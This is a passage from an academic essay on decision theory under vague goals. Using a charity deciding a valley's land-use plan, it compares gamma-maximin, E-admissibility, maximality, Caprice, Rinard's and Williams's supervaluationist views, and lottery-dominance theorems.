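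The problem doesn't arise in the settings for which economists and statisticians designed gamma-maximin. Schervish and colleagues assume that the agent has one settled utility function and is unsure only about probabilities, so all the expected values are in the same units. A vague goal has no single utility function. Whoever applies gamma-maximin to it has to decide how many species are worth as much as a given area of undisturbed land, because a goal that specified this would not be vague in this way.

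A rule based on regret is only partly better, because it still needs the members of the set to share a unit of value, though not a zero point. In the version Bradley describes, an option's regret on each member is the gap between its value and the highest value on the menu, and the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 10 for each sharpening, 5 for staying vague, and 6 or 4 for evenness, so this rule also forbids both sharpenings. Adding 10 to u2 leaves every gap the same. But if we multiply u2 by 10, the largest regret of sharpening to u2 is still 10, while that of staying vague rises to 50 and that of evenness to at least 40, so the rule selects sharpening to u2.

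### Levi's second test

Several options are often E-admissible, and Levi allows an agent to choose among them by a further test. One such test is based on security, which can mean an option's worst possible outcome or, as in his main illustration, its lowest expected value. The agent first discards every option that isn't best under any member of the set, then applies gamma-maximin, choosing the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. Levi stresses that the appeal to security reflects a secondary concern of the agent's own, not pessimism about which member is right. The agent considers security only once the members of the set can't rule out any more options. He doesn't think rationality requires this test, and other secondary tests are possible.

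In the valley, the first stage keeps only the two sharpenings. Each has a lowest value of 0, so the second stage keeps both. The table compares this result with the others.

| Rule | Permitted when evenness is worth 4 | Permitted when evenness is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility (and Caprice) | both sharpenings | both sharpenings |
| Maximality | both sharpenings, staying vague | both sharpenings, evenness |
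| E-admissibility, then security | both sharpenings | both sharpenings |
| Gamma-maximin | staying vague | evenness |
| Status-quo rule | staying vague | evenness |

In the third row, the trustees may sharpen to u1 only because they could also sharpen to u2. Suppose they cannot sharpen to u2, perhaps because no manager who cares only about undisturbed land will take the job. The best remaining option on u2 is then staying vague if evenness is worth 4, or evenness if it is worth 6. That option becomes E-admissible alongside sharpening to u1, and its lowest value is 5 or 6, while the lowest value of sharpening to u1 is 0. The trustees may therefore no longer sharpen to u1. This breaks contraction consistency, the condition that the restaurant example illustrated, and Bradley counts it as a serious fault in Levi's combined rule. Levi accepts such reversals as a consequence of having no single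 ranking.

The security test also has the problem of scale. If we add 3 to every value of u2, sharpening to u1 has a lowest value of 3 while sharpening to u2 still has a lowest value of 0, so only sharpening to u1 passes.

Williams suggests a milder reading, on which Caprice determines whether an action is permissible and a second test like Levi's determines whether it is reckless. Trustees who sharpened to u1 when they could not have sharpened to u2 would then fail the second test and be acting recklessly, but their action would still be permissible.

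### The case for and against caution

The first three rules in the table permit the sharpenings, while the last two, gamma-maximin and the status-quo rule, forbid them. So the first conclusion drawn from self-endorsement depends on whether either of those two rules is a requirement of rationality.

Gamma-maximin has an advantage that Gärdenfors and Sahlin claimed for it. Because it gives each option a single number, it ranks all options from best to worst, and its choices remain consistent when options are added or removed. But it violates independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them the agent chooses. Suppose the trustees' choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and plan B goes ahead if it lands tails. Sharpening to u1 is then worth 5 on both functions. If plan C is worth 4, evenness is worth 2 on u1 and 7 on u2. Gamma-maximin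 therefore ranks sharpening above evenness, although it ranks evenness higher without the coin and the trustees' options on heads are the same as before. According to Bradley, agents who violate independence will sometimes pay to avoid free information.

Bradley adds that the rule can fail to reject a plainly inferior option. He compares a bet that pays £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads with one that pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the agent has no idea how the coin is biased, the lowest expected value of each bet is 0, so gamma-maximin treats them as equally good. The same would happen in the valley if the choice were between two species plans that both scored 0 on u2 but scored 10 and 7 on u1.

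The usual motive for gamma-maximin is also weaker for vague goals than for unsettled probabilities. A bettor who doesn't know how a coin is biased may reasonably guard against the bias that would hurt most, since that could be the coin's actual bias. The charity faces no such danger. On the supervaluationist view, there is no hidden fact that u2 was the right reading, so the 0 that u2 assigns to sharpening is not a loss the trustees might later discover. They might understandably still want a compromise that is tolerable on every reading of the goal, but they could lack that preference without being irrational. Weirich likewise defends the more permissive rule, arguing that nothing supports a stricter requirement, provided that the description of each outcome already includes the risk involved.

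Bewley claims less for the status-quo rule. He notes that without inertia, choices among options the agent cannot compare would be arbitrary, and that inertia keeps such choices from forming cycles. It also simplifies life, since people need not revise their plans whenever something new turns up, and it could explain why people who disagree about the future so rarely bet with each other. But he describes inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, not implied by it. His theory therefore describes agents who don't sharpen, and doesn't show that sharpening would be irrational for them.

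### E-admissibility or maximality

Both rules permit every sharpening in the valley's original menu, so they disagree about options that no member ranks first. Levi's main objection to maximality uses two nearly identical pairs of bets. In the first pair, one bet wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. The agent may also decline both, and has not ruled out any probability for the hypothesis. If that probability is x, the bets have expected values of 100x − 45 and 55 − 100x. These always add up to 10, so at least one is positive, and declining, which is worth 0, never ranks first.

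In the second pair, each bet wins $45 or loses $55, and the expected values are 100x − 55 and 45 − 100x. When x is between 0.45 and 0.55, both are negative, so declining has the highest expected value. E-admissibility permits the agent to decline in the second case but not in the first. Maximality permits declining in both, because it depends only on whether all members agree about each pair of options, and here they agree about none. Levi thinks this throws away information the agent has. He once allowed maximality in some special cases, but gave that up after Teddy Seidenfeld criticized it.

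His objection is especially strong for a vague goal. When evenness is worth 6, neither member ranks it first, so it is settled that evenness is not the best option. Maximality still permits the trustees to adopt it, because no single option is ranked above it by both members. The two rules would permit the same options if the menu also contained every lottery over its options and the set were closed and convex, but neither condition holds here.

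Bradley defends maximality by appealing to union consistency, the condition that an option the agent may choose from each of two menus should remain permissible when the menus are combined. For example, a diner who would order steak over fish, and also over chicken, should be able to order steak when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this condition. If evenness is worth 6, the trustees may choose it over sharpening to u1, because u2 ranks evenness higher, and over sharpening to u2, because u1 ranks evenness higher. But they can no longer choose evenness when both sharpenings are available.

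Levi has a good answer, which is that choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit the agent to the view that one particular function is correct. The two permissions to choose evenness came from different members, and neither member ranks evenness first once its own sharpening is available. The steak example is persuasive because we imagine one diner with one set of tastes. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) reaches a similar view about unclear probabilities, arguing that a choice that aims to be robust inherently depends on the menu and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

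A more common complaint against maximality is that it permits too much. This applies to some extent to E-admissibility too, since both rules permit more sharpenings as a goal becomes vaguer. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a recent essay in defence of maximality, discusses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Someone who cares impartially about the whole future compares a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets may affect population growth, and through it natural resources, technology and the survival of civilisation. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour the bed net charity and others favour the wish-granting charity, so maximality permits a donation to either.

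The essay replies that the breadth of the goal is to blame. Maximality gives firm advice about modest goals, such as avoiding serious injury, because no reasonable set of probabilities makes wandering blindly along a road as safe as using the pavement. The valley example supports this, since maximality forbids the quarry in both versions. If the founders had written only "do something good for the valley", maximality would permit many more sharpenings, and the trustees should blame the founders' wording for that, not the rule.

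The essay also argues that an agent can choose among the permitted options on other grounds, such as a duty unrelated to total consequences. The trustees might sharpen to u1 because they once promised a donor to protect rare beetles. This works only if the admissible set leaves out something the agent cares about. If u1 and u2 already account for promises, the values in the table reflect the promise, and the trustees can only pick arbitrarily.

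Bradley holds that passing the maximality test is necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient. An option that fails has a real flaw, but one that passes need not be good. He compares the test to a vegetarian rejecting every dish on the menu that contains meat. The dishes that remain need not be equally good, or even good. Sharpening to u1 passes, so its low ranking under u2 is not enough to rule it out. According to Rinard, in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, whether it is therefore permitted may have no settled answer when the members of the set disagree.

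## Whether a contested sharpening is permissible or only not clearly wrong

The decision rules compared so far all sort options into those the agent may choose and those it may not. Susanna Rinard thinks this is a mistake when the probability functions in the agent's set disagree. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, she treats such a set as a case of vagueness and applies the supervaluationist test to claims about what the agent may do. An action is settled as permissible if it is permissible according to every function, and settled as impermissible if it is impermissible according to every function. If the functions disagree, it is unsettled whether the action is permissible.

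The theory needs no special decision rule. Roberts (2013) reached the same view earlier in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, which keeps the ordinary rule that an option is permissible if and only if it maximises expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs and goals. If it is vague what the agent believes, it can be vague what the rule permits. The same is true of a vague goal. "The trustees may sharpen to u1" means that no available option ranks higher than doing so on the charity's utility function, and that phrase can refer to u1 or to u2.

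| Option | Permissible by u1? | Permissible by u2? | Rinard's theory | Caprice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen to u1 | yes | no | unsettled | permissible |
| Sharpen to u2 | no | yes | unsettled | permissible |
| Stay vague | no | no | impermissible | impermissible |
| Adopt evenness (4 or 6) | no | no | impermissible | impermissible |
| Adopt revenue | no | no | impermissible | impermissible |

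Caprice permits an option if at least one member supports it. It forbids the same three options, so the two theories differ only about the sharpenings. Rinard thinks others overlooked her view because they assumed that an acceptable decision theory must classify each action as permissible or impermissible. Nobody expects a theory of tallness to classify every man as tall or not tall, and it can leave a man of 1.8 metres unclassified.

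### Two bets and two valleys

Part of the case for Rinard's theory is that it handles an example that the philosopher Adam Elga used against sets of probabilities. In Roberts's version, an agent's probabilities for a hypothesis H range from below 0.4 to above 0.6. Bet A wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The agent must decide on A before being offered B, but knows that both are coming. Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

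If the probability of H is p, bet A is worth 25p − 10 and bet B is worth 15 − 25p. A is a bad bet when p is below 0.4, and B is a bad bet when p is above 0.6. Caprice, applied to one choice at a time, therefore permits the agent to refuse A and then to refuse B.

A defender of Caprice can instead apply the rule to whole sequences of choices, which forbids refusing both bets because no value of p favours doing so. Elga responds by comparing someone who has just refused A with someone who was never offered it. When B is offered, the two have the same options, payoffs and beliefs about H, yet the amended rule requires only the first to accept B.

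On the supervaluationist view, each refusal is an unsettled case. It is settled that an agent who refuses both bets has made at least one mistake, but not which refusal was the mistake. Whether A was ever offered makes no difference to what the agent should do about B, because the agent should refuse B if p is above 0.6 and accept it if p is below 0.6 in either case. So, Roberts concludes, it is settled that rationality requires the same of both people, but not what it requires. Bradley (2018), in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, reports that Rinard handles the example the same way.

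A vague goal can produce the same pattern. Suppose the charity owns two similar valleys and its scores add up across them. The trustees choose plan A for the first valley and plan B for the second, which gives a total of 10 on each function. Plan A in both valleys would have scored 20 on u1, and plan B in both would have scored 20 on u2. The second choice was wrong according to u1 and the first was wrong according to u2, so it is settled that one of the choices was wrong, but not which one.

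That may seem harsh, because dividing the valleys looks like a sensible compromise. Bradley makes a similar complaint about probabilities. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between a prize for drawing red and a prize for drawing blue, and then, for a separate draw, between a prize for "not blue" and a prize for "not red". Many people choose red and then "not red", because they know those chances are 1/3 and 2/3. But if the probability of blue is below 1/3, "not blue" was the better second choice, and if it is above 1/3, blue was the better first choice. Both choices are acceptable only if the probability is exactly 1/3, and a slightly larger prize for blue removes even that exception. Rinard's theory therefore rules out a preference for known odds, although accommodating that preference is one of the usual reasons for using sets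 of probabilities.

Bradley's objection has less force against vague goals because the trustees, unlike someone drawing marbles, have no unknown fact to hedge against. If they are sure that dividing the valleys is right, their goal probably includes a wish for some of each, in which case u1 and u2 alone misdescribe it.

### Some sharpening is best, but none in particular

Both members agree that one of the two sharpenings is the best option, so this is settled. But they disagree about which one it is. If S means "it is settled that", then

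S(for some x, x is best) is true, but for some x, S(x is best) is false.

The puzzle of the heap has the same structure. One grain of sand is not a heap, and a million grains are. Every admissible way of making "heap" precise has a cutoff, a number n such that n grains are not a heap and n + 1 grains are. But the cutoff varies between them, so no particular one is settled.

Williams uses a row of coloured patches that runs from red to orange in steps too small to see. If 99 of the patches are borderline, the cutoff for "red" can fall in 100 places. "The cutoff is here" is then false on 99 of the 100 precisifications, wherever the speaker points, so people nearly always deny it. But "there is no cutoff anywhere" is false on all 100. Similarly, if a goal had a hundred members and each ranked a different plan first, any given sharpening would be wrong on 99 of them, but it would still be settled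 that one of the hundred was right.

Each member endorses being sharpened to itself, but it doesn't follow that the agent endorses sharpening, because "itself" refers to a different function for each member. Member u1 gives the u1 successor 10, and u2 gives the u2 successor 10. For the agent to endorse sharpening to u1, both members would have to rank the u1 successor first, and u2 gives it 0. Similarly, if each of two trustees wants to chair the board, they both agree with the sentence "I should be chair", but each candidate has only one vote.

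u1 and u2 both endorse one description of a sharpening, "being sharpened to what I really want". The description picks out u1 on u1 and u2 on u2, so the result is worth 10 either way. The agent therefore settledly wants, *de dicto*, to be sharpened to its real goal, but there is no particular function that it settledly wants, *de re*, to be sharpened to.

The trustees can't act on that description. They could hire a manager and write "maximise what the founders really wanted" into the contract, but the manager would then face the same problem of deciding whether to dig ponds. The manager could search the archives for the founders' goal if it were precise and merely unknown, but because it is vague, there is no precise goal to find.

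This argument does not refute Caprice, because Caprice's supporters claim that one endorsement is enough, not that the endorsements add up. Levi's reason was that an agent may decide by any function it has not ruled out. A supervaluationist can reply that if the trustees haven't ruled out u1, it follows only that sharpening to u1 is not clearly wrong, which is a weaker claim than that they may do it.

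### Can permission be vague?

Rinard's theory looks less contrived because permission is vague in other cases too. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) points out that you may save a friend instead of a few strangers but not instead of a large crowd, and that no exact number seems to mark the limit. For some numbers in between, it is a borderline case whether you may save your friend. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) mentions other such series, including one about how much blood one person may take from another without acting wrongly.

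But a vague ingredient doesn't always make permission vague. Williams notes that a moral code could forbid people to break promises and lift the ban whenever it is borderline whether a promise is involved. It would then sometimes be vague whether somebody had promised, but not what they should do. Caprice works similarly. It equates "permissible" with "best on at least one member", so once we have a list of the members, it is definite what is permissible, however vague the goal is.

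The disagreement is about what permission amounts to for an agent with a vague goal. Rinard is right if a permissible act is one that is best by the agent's goal, since permission then inherits the goal's vagueness, and Caprice is right if the act only has to be best on some admissible reading of the goal. An advantage of Rinard's definition is that everybody already uses it for precise goals. Even under Caprice, it can be unsettled whether the trustees may sharpen to a function that gives insects half weight, if it is borderline whether that function belongs to the charity's set.

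One could also deny that the valley is a case of vagueness. Williams discusses someone with a bag of goods to donate who must turn left for an arts charity or right for a homeless charity, and who cannot find a rate of exchange between the two kinds of good. Following the philosopher John Broome, he thinks there is no fact about the rate. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such puzzles do not come from indeterminacy. If she is right, species and undisturbed land may be two values in conflict, in which case the supervaluationist argument does not apply. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, replies that the features Chang finds in conflicts of value also appear in cases of indeterminacy without such conflict.

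### Immunity from neutral criticism

Williams proposes a status between "permissible" and "unsettled". Suppose you may have promised Mary at a party to vote for her as party president, and you later learn that her rival Fred has much better policies. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were rather drunk, so what you did is a borderline case of promising. You ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised.

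Anyone who criticises your vote has to take a side on whether you made a promise, which the facts leave open. They have to claim that you made no promise if you voted for Mary, or that you did if you voted for Fred. Someone who stays neutral can't criticise either vote. In his earlier paper, Williams compares such acts to ones that a country has decriminalised but not made legal, which nobody punishes whether or not they are still against the law.

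He therefore counts a choice as "decision permissible" if it is not settled that the choice is impermissible. Both sharpenings are decision permissible. A critic who objects that the ponds will spoil untouched land is assuming that the charity's goal is u2. A critic can object to the quarry without assuming either reading, because the quarry is bad for the valley on both.

But Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, found a case in which a neutral critic does have something to say. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the woman who comes out will be Alice. She has three options:

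- Wealth: the woman who comes out gets $20,000.
- Pittance: the woman gets $1.
- Generous: the woman watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000.

Alice hates Bob and would rather he stayed poor, but if she has to watch him receive money, a sense of family duty makes her value it as much as her own. She doesn't care how much money strangers have. If the woman is Alice, Generous is best, Wealth is second and Pittance is last. If the woman is someone else, Wealth and Pittance tie for first and Generous is last.

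Pittance is therefore among the best options on one reading. Whether it is permissible is unsettled on Rinard's theory, and it passes Williams's test. But choosing it would be absurd, because Wealth is at least as good on both readings and better on one. A critic can point this out without any view about who comes out of the Cabinet.

The valley case would have the same structure if the successor could also choose a fifth plan, worth 10 on u1 and 3 on u2, that brought in as many species as plan A with less digging. A manager who cared only about species would be indifferent between the two and might choose A. A neutral critic could then blame the trustees for not telling the manager to break ties in favour of undisturbed land. Bales suggests adding the condition that an unsettled option is worth choosing only if no other option is at least as good on every reading and better on some. In the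 original menu both sharpenings meet this condition, because nothing else scores 10 on u1 or 10 on u2, so Williams's verdict on the valley still holds.

Bales also sketches a defence of Rinard's side. Perhaps there is no fact about whether Pittance is worth choosing, and such options merely strike us as less attractive. This is hard to believe in Alice's case, because she has a reason to prefer $20,000 to $1 on one reading and no reason to prefer the $1 on either.

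### Acting without a settled answer

Williams complains that Rinard's theory, applied to a case like his, yields only the verdict that it is indeterminate how to act, which makes the need for guidance more pressing. This is partly fair. The theory does rule out opening the quarry, but it gives the trustees no advice about which member to sharpen to. Caprice permits either choice, which is advice they can follow, though it doesn't help them pick one. On any of the three views, they would probably choose one of the two sharpenings. Afterwards, a believer in Caprice could say that they had done nothing wrong, and Williams could say that no neutral person was in a position to blame them. Rinard could say only that there was no fact about whether they had done wrong.

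The difference matters more when one of the options is uncontested. Williams imagines that you have promised to bring a bowerbird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Obviously you should bring the spoon. In the valley case, suppose the trustees could either carry out a plan worth 10 on both functions or hire a species manager who would choose plan A. Hiring the manager still ties for first place on u1, so Caprice permits it. On Rinard's theory, carrying out the plan is settledly permissible and hiring the manager isn't, which is a good reason to prefer the plan. Williams counts bringing either the spoon or the fork as decision permissible, but adds that a moral agent would take the spoon, because it is the only reliable way to do what is right.

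Reliability also explains why an arbitrary choice can leave the chooser uneasy. Williams holds that an agent in this position has to make up its mind and will then judge that it acted rightly, but must admit that the same process could easily have led to the opposite choice. He regards this as a fault in the agent, not the act, since an unreliable coffee machine sometimes makes great coffee. The charity would be in a similar position. After sharpening to u1, it would approve of its choice because u1 ranks that choice first. But it would have approved just as firmly of sharpening to u2 if it had done that instead, so its later approval is no evidence that it chose well.

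Some theorists would let the trustees choose by counting or weighing the members. Williams suggests that if truth comes in degrees, an agent should take the option that is permissible to the highest degree, which we can measure by the share of members that rank it first. The two sharpenings then tie. But if there were one species function and ninety-nine measures of undisturbed land, the trustees could no longer sharpen to the species function, so the verdict would depend on how finely somebody had divided up the measures of land.

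Bales considers adding up each option's values across the members and choosing an option with the highest total. Each sharpening totals 10, as does staying vague. Evenness totals 8 if it is worth 4 on each member and 12 if it is worth 6, so the trustees may sharpen to either member in the first case but must adopt evenness in the second. Bales thinks this kind of hedging is reasonable if vagueness resembles uncertainty, and leaves open whether it does. On the supervaluationist view, the resemblance is weak. The rule needs a common scale for u1 and u2, and an unweighted total ranks the options as expected value would if the members were equally likely to be correct. If no fact makes one member correct, those probabilities don't measure anything.

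A vague goal doesn't necessarily call for a vague successor. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, rejects a parallel inference about belief. Many philosophers hold that when the evidence is too thin to support any precise probability, a rational person must have an imprecise one. Carr answers that if it is indeterminate what the evidence supports, then it is indeterminate which probability the person should have, and a precise one may still always be permissible. Similarly, the founders' words may leave it unsettled whether the manager should follow u1 or u2, but it doesn't follow that the manager should follow neither.

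## Whether every member rejects replacement by an outside goal

The members of the charity's set disagree about each sharpening, but the second conclusion drawn from self-endorsement is that they all reject replacement by a goal from outside the set. Let w be any outside goal whose maximiser would do something suboptimal on both u1 and u2. Then u1 and u2 each rank their own maximiser above the w-maximiser. Each member prefers some sharpening to the replacement, so the goal as a whole seems to reject the replacement.

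But the members prefer different sharpenings. Everyone at a table may prefer some other dish to the soup without there being any dish that everyone prefers to it. If x_w is the option of adopting w, self-endorsement supports the first of these two claims and not the second:

for every u in U, there is an option y with u(y) > u(x_w)

there is an option y such that, for every u in U, u(y) > u(x_w)

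Only the second makes the replacement unanimously dispreferred. If the first were enough for rejection, the members would reject sharpenings too. When the evenness goal leads to a plan worth 4, u2 ranks both the evenness successor and the u1 successor below its own, with the u1 successor lower, at 0. So if being ranked below some other option counted against replacement, it would count at least as much against sharpening to u1.

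### Three replacements

We assume for now that the trustees cannot keep the goal vague and must choose among changes of goal. They may also choose a sharpening at random, for example by tossing a coin.

| Replacement | Value on u1 and u2 | Does one sharpening beat it on both? | Does a lottery over the two sharpenings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −2 and −2 | yes, either one | yes |
| Evenness, first version | 4 and 4 | no | yes |
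| Evenness, second version | 6 and 6 | no | no |

The conclusion is true for revenue because both members rank either sharpening above the quarry, but that ranking depends partly on the numbers. Suppose the ponds of plan A ruined so much untouched land that A was worth −5 on u2, and that forbidding all work let scrub crowd out so many species that B was worth −5 on u1. Then u1 would rank the quarry above B, u2 would rank it above A, and neither sharpening would be better than the quarry on both functions. A fair coin toss between the sharpenings would still be better on both, since it would be worth (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 on each.

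Evenness at 4 is already in that position. Each member ranks it below its own sharpening and above the rival's. If the trustees sharpen to u1 with probability q and to u2 otherwise, the lottery is worth 10q on u1 and 10(1 − q) on u2. Both values exceed 4 when q is between 0.4 and 0.6. The fair toss is one such lottery, worth 5 on each, so both members rank evenness below it, though there is no single sharpening that both rank above evenness.

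When evenness is worth 6 on both u1 and u2, a lottery over the sharpenings would need q above 0.6 to beat it on u1 and below 0.4 to beat it on u2, so no lottery can do both. The lottery's two values always add up to 10, so it can beat evenness on both only if evenness is worth less than 5. The second conclusion therefore fails here. Each member ranks something above the replacement, but they don't both rank any one sharpening, or any lottery over sharpenings, above it.

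Comparing the plans two at a time gives the same results for 4 and 6, because in both versions u1 ranks A above C and C above B, and u2 ranks them in reverse. Levi built his two sets of bets to make this point against maximality, and a coin toss also distinguishes them. A fair toss between the bets that win $55 or lose $45 gains $5 on average whatever happens, which is better than declining. With prizes of $45 and losses of $55, the toss loses $5 on average whatever happens.

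### Preferring the toss without preferring either result

The verdict on evenness at 4 assumes that a lottery can be better than an option even when none of the lottery's possible results is, which some decision theorists dispute. The charity prefers the toss to evenness. But it doesn't prefer sharpening to u1 over evenness, because u2 doesn't rank that sharpening higher, and it doesn't prefer sharpening to u2 over evenness, because u1 doesn't rank that one higher.

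Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who could gain four apples and lose two oranges, or lose two apples and gain four oranges. The consumer has no preference between either trade and making no trade. A fair toss between the trades gains one apple and one orange on average, and the consumer would certainly like an extra apple and an extra orange. But the toss will result in one of the two trades, and the consumer prefers neither of them to making no trade. The valley has the same structure. Compared with evenness at 4, one sharpening gains 6 on u1 and loses 4 on u2, the other does the opposite, and the average is a gain of 1 on each.

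Lederman turns the intuition into an axiom, Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. He then shows that an agent with such gaps in its preferences cannot satisfy both this axiom and independence, the condition that gamma-maximin violates. The main argument can use his numbers. In it, (x, y) means a gain of x apples and y oranges, and the consumer is assumed to value a gamble in one kind of fruit at its average.

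1. A fair toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is as good as no trade, and so is one between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By independence, a gamble with these four results, all equally likely, is also as good as no trade.
2. Improve two of the results, changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the new gamble is better than no trade.
3. Regroup the results. (0, 4) and (−4, 4) differ only in apples, so a toss between them is as good as (−2, 4). Likewise, a toss between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
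4. A fair toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is therefore better than no trade.

That is the toss the consumer started with, and Negative Dominance forbids preferring it. Weaker assumptions also produce the conflict, including ones that let the consumer be cautious about risk or care less about each further apple. Lederman would rather give up independence, and he proves that a theory without it is consistent. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) instead combines Negative Dominance with a principle it calls Personal Good to argue that there are no gaps in value, though it concedes that the two principles also conflict without gaps once a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes.

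If the goal is vague, one reply keeps both principles, in a sense. Lederman observes that every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies Negative Dominance, and each member of the charity's set has complete preferences. The toss is better than evenness on both u1 and u2. One of its results, sharpening to u1, is also better than evenness on u1, and the other result is better on u2. It is therefore settled that some result of the toss is better than evenness, but not which one. Negative Dominance, applied to the charity's settled preferences, requires a particular result to be settledly better. A supervaluationist has no reason to accept that requirement, just as they have no reason to accept that a vague word must have a particular settled cutoff.

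The reply works because each precisification is an ordinary expected-utility function, so it wouldn't help somebody whose preferences had gaps for a reason other than vagueness. The toss's advantage also ends when the coin lands, because the trustees then have one of the sharpenings, which they do not prefer to evenness.

### The theorem about lotteries

The lottery's advantage over evenness at 4 was not an accident. The example from Schervish and colleagues in which gamma-maximin selects a sure 0.4 has the same pattern, since a fair toss between the other two options has an expected value of 0.5 at every probability. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a less symmetrical case. The probability that a coin lands heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a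 third pays 2.35 either way. Neither of the first two beats the third at every probability in the range. But a lottery that gives the first bet with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.4 however the coin lands.

No probability in the range makes any of these losing options best. Schervish and colleagues prove a general result for cases where there are finitely many states, the payoffs have a fixed upper and lower limit, and the agent's set of probability functions is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and closed (it contains its own border). If no function in the set makes an option best, then some lottery over the options that are best on at least one function has a higher expected value than that option on every function in the set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, trace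 a version for the set of all probability functions to a 1984 theorem by Pearce.

Troffaes proves the converse in one line. If an option is best on some function, it scores at least as high on that function as each rival, and so at least as high as any average of the rivals' scores. No lottery over the rivals can therefore beat it on every function. Peter Walley had already proved that E-admissibility and maximality agree when the menu contains every lottery over its options and the set of functions is convex and closed, and the two halves together explain why.

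The proofs never use the fact that the weights are probabilities of states. They need only weights that are not negative and that add up to 1, so members of a vague goal can take the place of states. In the original setting, an option is a list of payoffs, one for each state, and a probability function averages them. In the valley, an option is a pair of values, one on u1 and one on u2, and a weight λ averages them into a new utility function:

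u_λ(x) = λu1(x) + (1 − λ)u2(x)

The weight λ measures how much species count in a further, perfectly precise goal that also values undisturbed land, not the chance that u1 is the right reading of the charity's goal. *A fungibility theorem* presents a related result, credited to Stuart Armstrong, directly for policies and several value functions. The result assumes that for any two policies and any proportion, there is a third policy whose value on every function is the corresponding weighted average. Choosing between the two policies by tossing a weighted coin is one such policy.

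Now let the menu contain the replacement x_w and a sharpening to each member of the set. Translated, the theorem runs:

If U is convex and closed, and no u in U ranks x_w at the top of this menu, then some lottery L over within-set sharpenings has u(L) > u(x_w) for every u in U.

The theorem requires a convex set, and the charity's stipulated set is not convex because it contains u1 and u2 but none of their averages. When evenness is worth 6, neither u1 nor u2 ranks it first, but no lottery over their sharpenings beats it.

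Its conclusion is also useful to the trustees only if the lottery is available. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that menus contain all such mixtures. Levi calls such menus the exception, and points out that on Walley's assumption nobody could face a choice between just two options. A charity's constitution might well forbid its trustees to settle its purpose by tossing a coin. Then, at 4, both members would still rank the toss above evenness, but the trustees couldn't use it, and no change they could make would beat evenness on both functions.

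### A picture of the proof

With two functions, the proof can be drawn as a graph, with λ from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. Each plan is a straight line, because its value on u_λ is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. Plan A rises from 0 to 10, and plan B falls from 10 to 0. The higher of these two lines at each point forms a V, with its lowest point at λ = 0.5, where the value is 5. Plan C is a flat line.

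When C is worth 4, its line lies entirely below the V, so no weighting of species and undisturbed land ranks C first. The line for C and the region on and above the V are both convex and don't touch, so another straight line fits between them, such as a flat one at 4.5.

The height of any such line at the right-hand end is a value on u1, and its height at the left-hand end is a value on u2. The line never rises above the V, so it is no higher than 5 at the middle, and its two end heights add up to at most 10. The two values of any lottery over A and B add up to exactly 10, so some lottery does at least as well as the line at both ends. That lottery beats C on u1, on u2 and on every average of the two. But when C is worth 6, its line rises above the V between 0.4 and 0.6, so no line fits between them, and the functions with weights in that range rank C first. Schervish and colleagues argue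 in the same way for any finite number of states, using flat surfaces instead of lines.

The argument can fail if the set is missing part of its border, because the shapes may then come arbitrarily close without meeting. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can read as three utility functions.

| Plan | Value on u1 | Value on u2 | Value on u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
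| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Let a, b and c be the weights on the three functions. The first plan is always worth 0.2, the second a, and the third 0.2 + b − 2a. Suppose the set contains the averages for which a is at most 1/3 and b is less than 2a. It also contains the part of the edge b = 2a where a is greater than 0.2, but not the rest of that edge.

No member ranks the third plan first. It ties with the first plan but loses to the second on the part of the edge that belongs to the set, and it loses to the first everywhere else. Yet no lottery over the first two plans beats the third on every member. A lottery that never selects the second plan only ties with the third on the edge. A lottery that gives the second plan any chance is worth less than 0.2 when a is below 0.2, so it loses to the third plan on members close enough to the missing part of the edge. If we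 add the single average with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, all three plans tie there at 0.2. The third plan is then among the best on one member, so the theorem no longer has to explain why no lottery beats it on every member.

This exception probably matters little for vague goals. Schervish and colleagues show that if the menu is finite, the theorem still holds when the whole border is missing. In that case, the theorem can fail only for a goal that includes one part of its border and excludes another, and it is hard to imagine a charity's founders wording a goal that way.

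### An outside goal that acts like a member

Suppose the founders had meant that species and undisturbed land both matter and had left open only how much each counts. The admissible set would then contain u_λ for every λ from 0 to 1, including the equal-weight average:

| Plan | Value on the equal-weight average | Value on evenness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C, worth 6 on both functions | 6 | 6 |
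| D | −2 | −2 |

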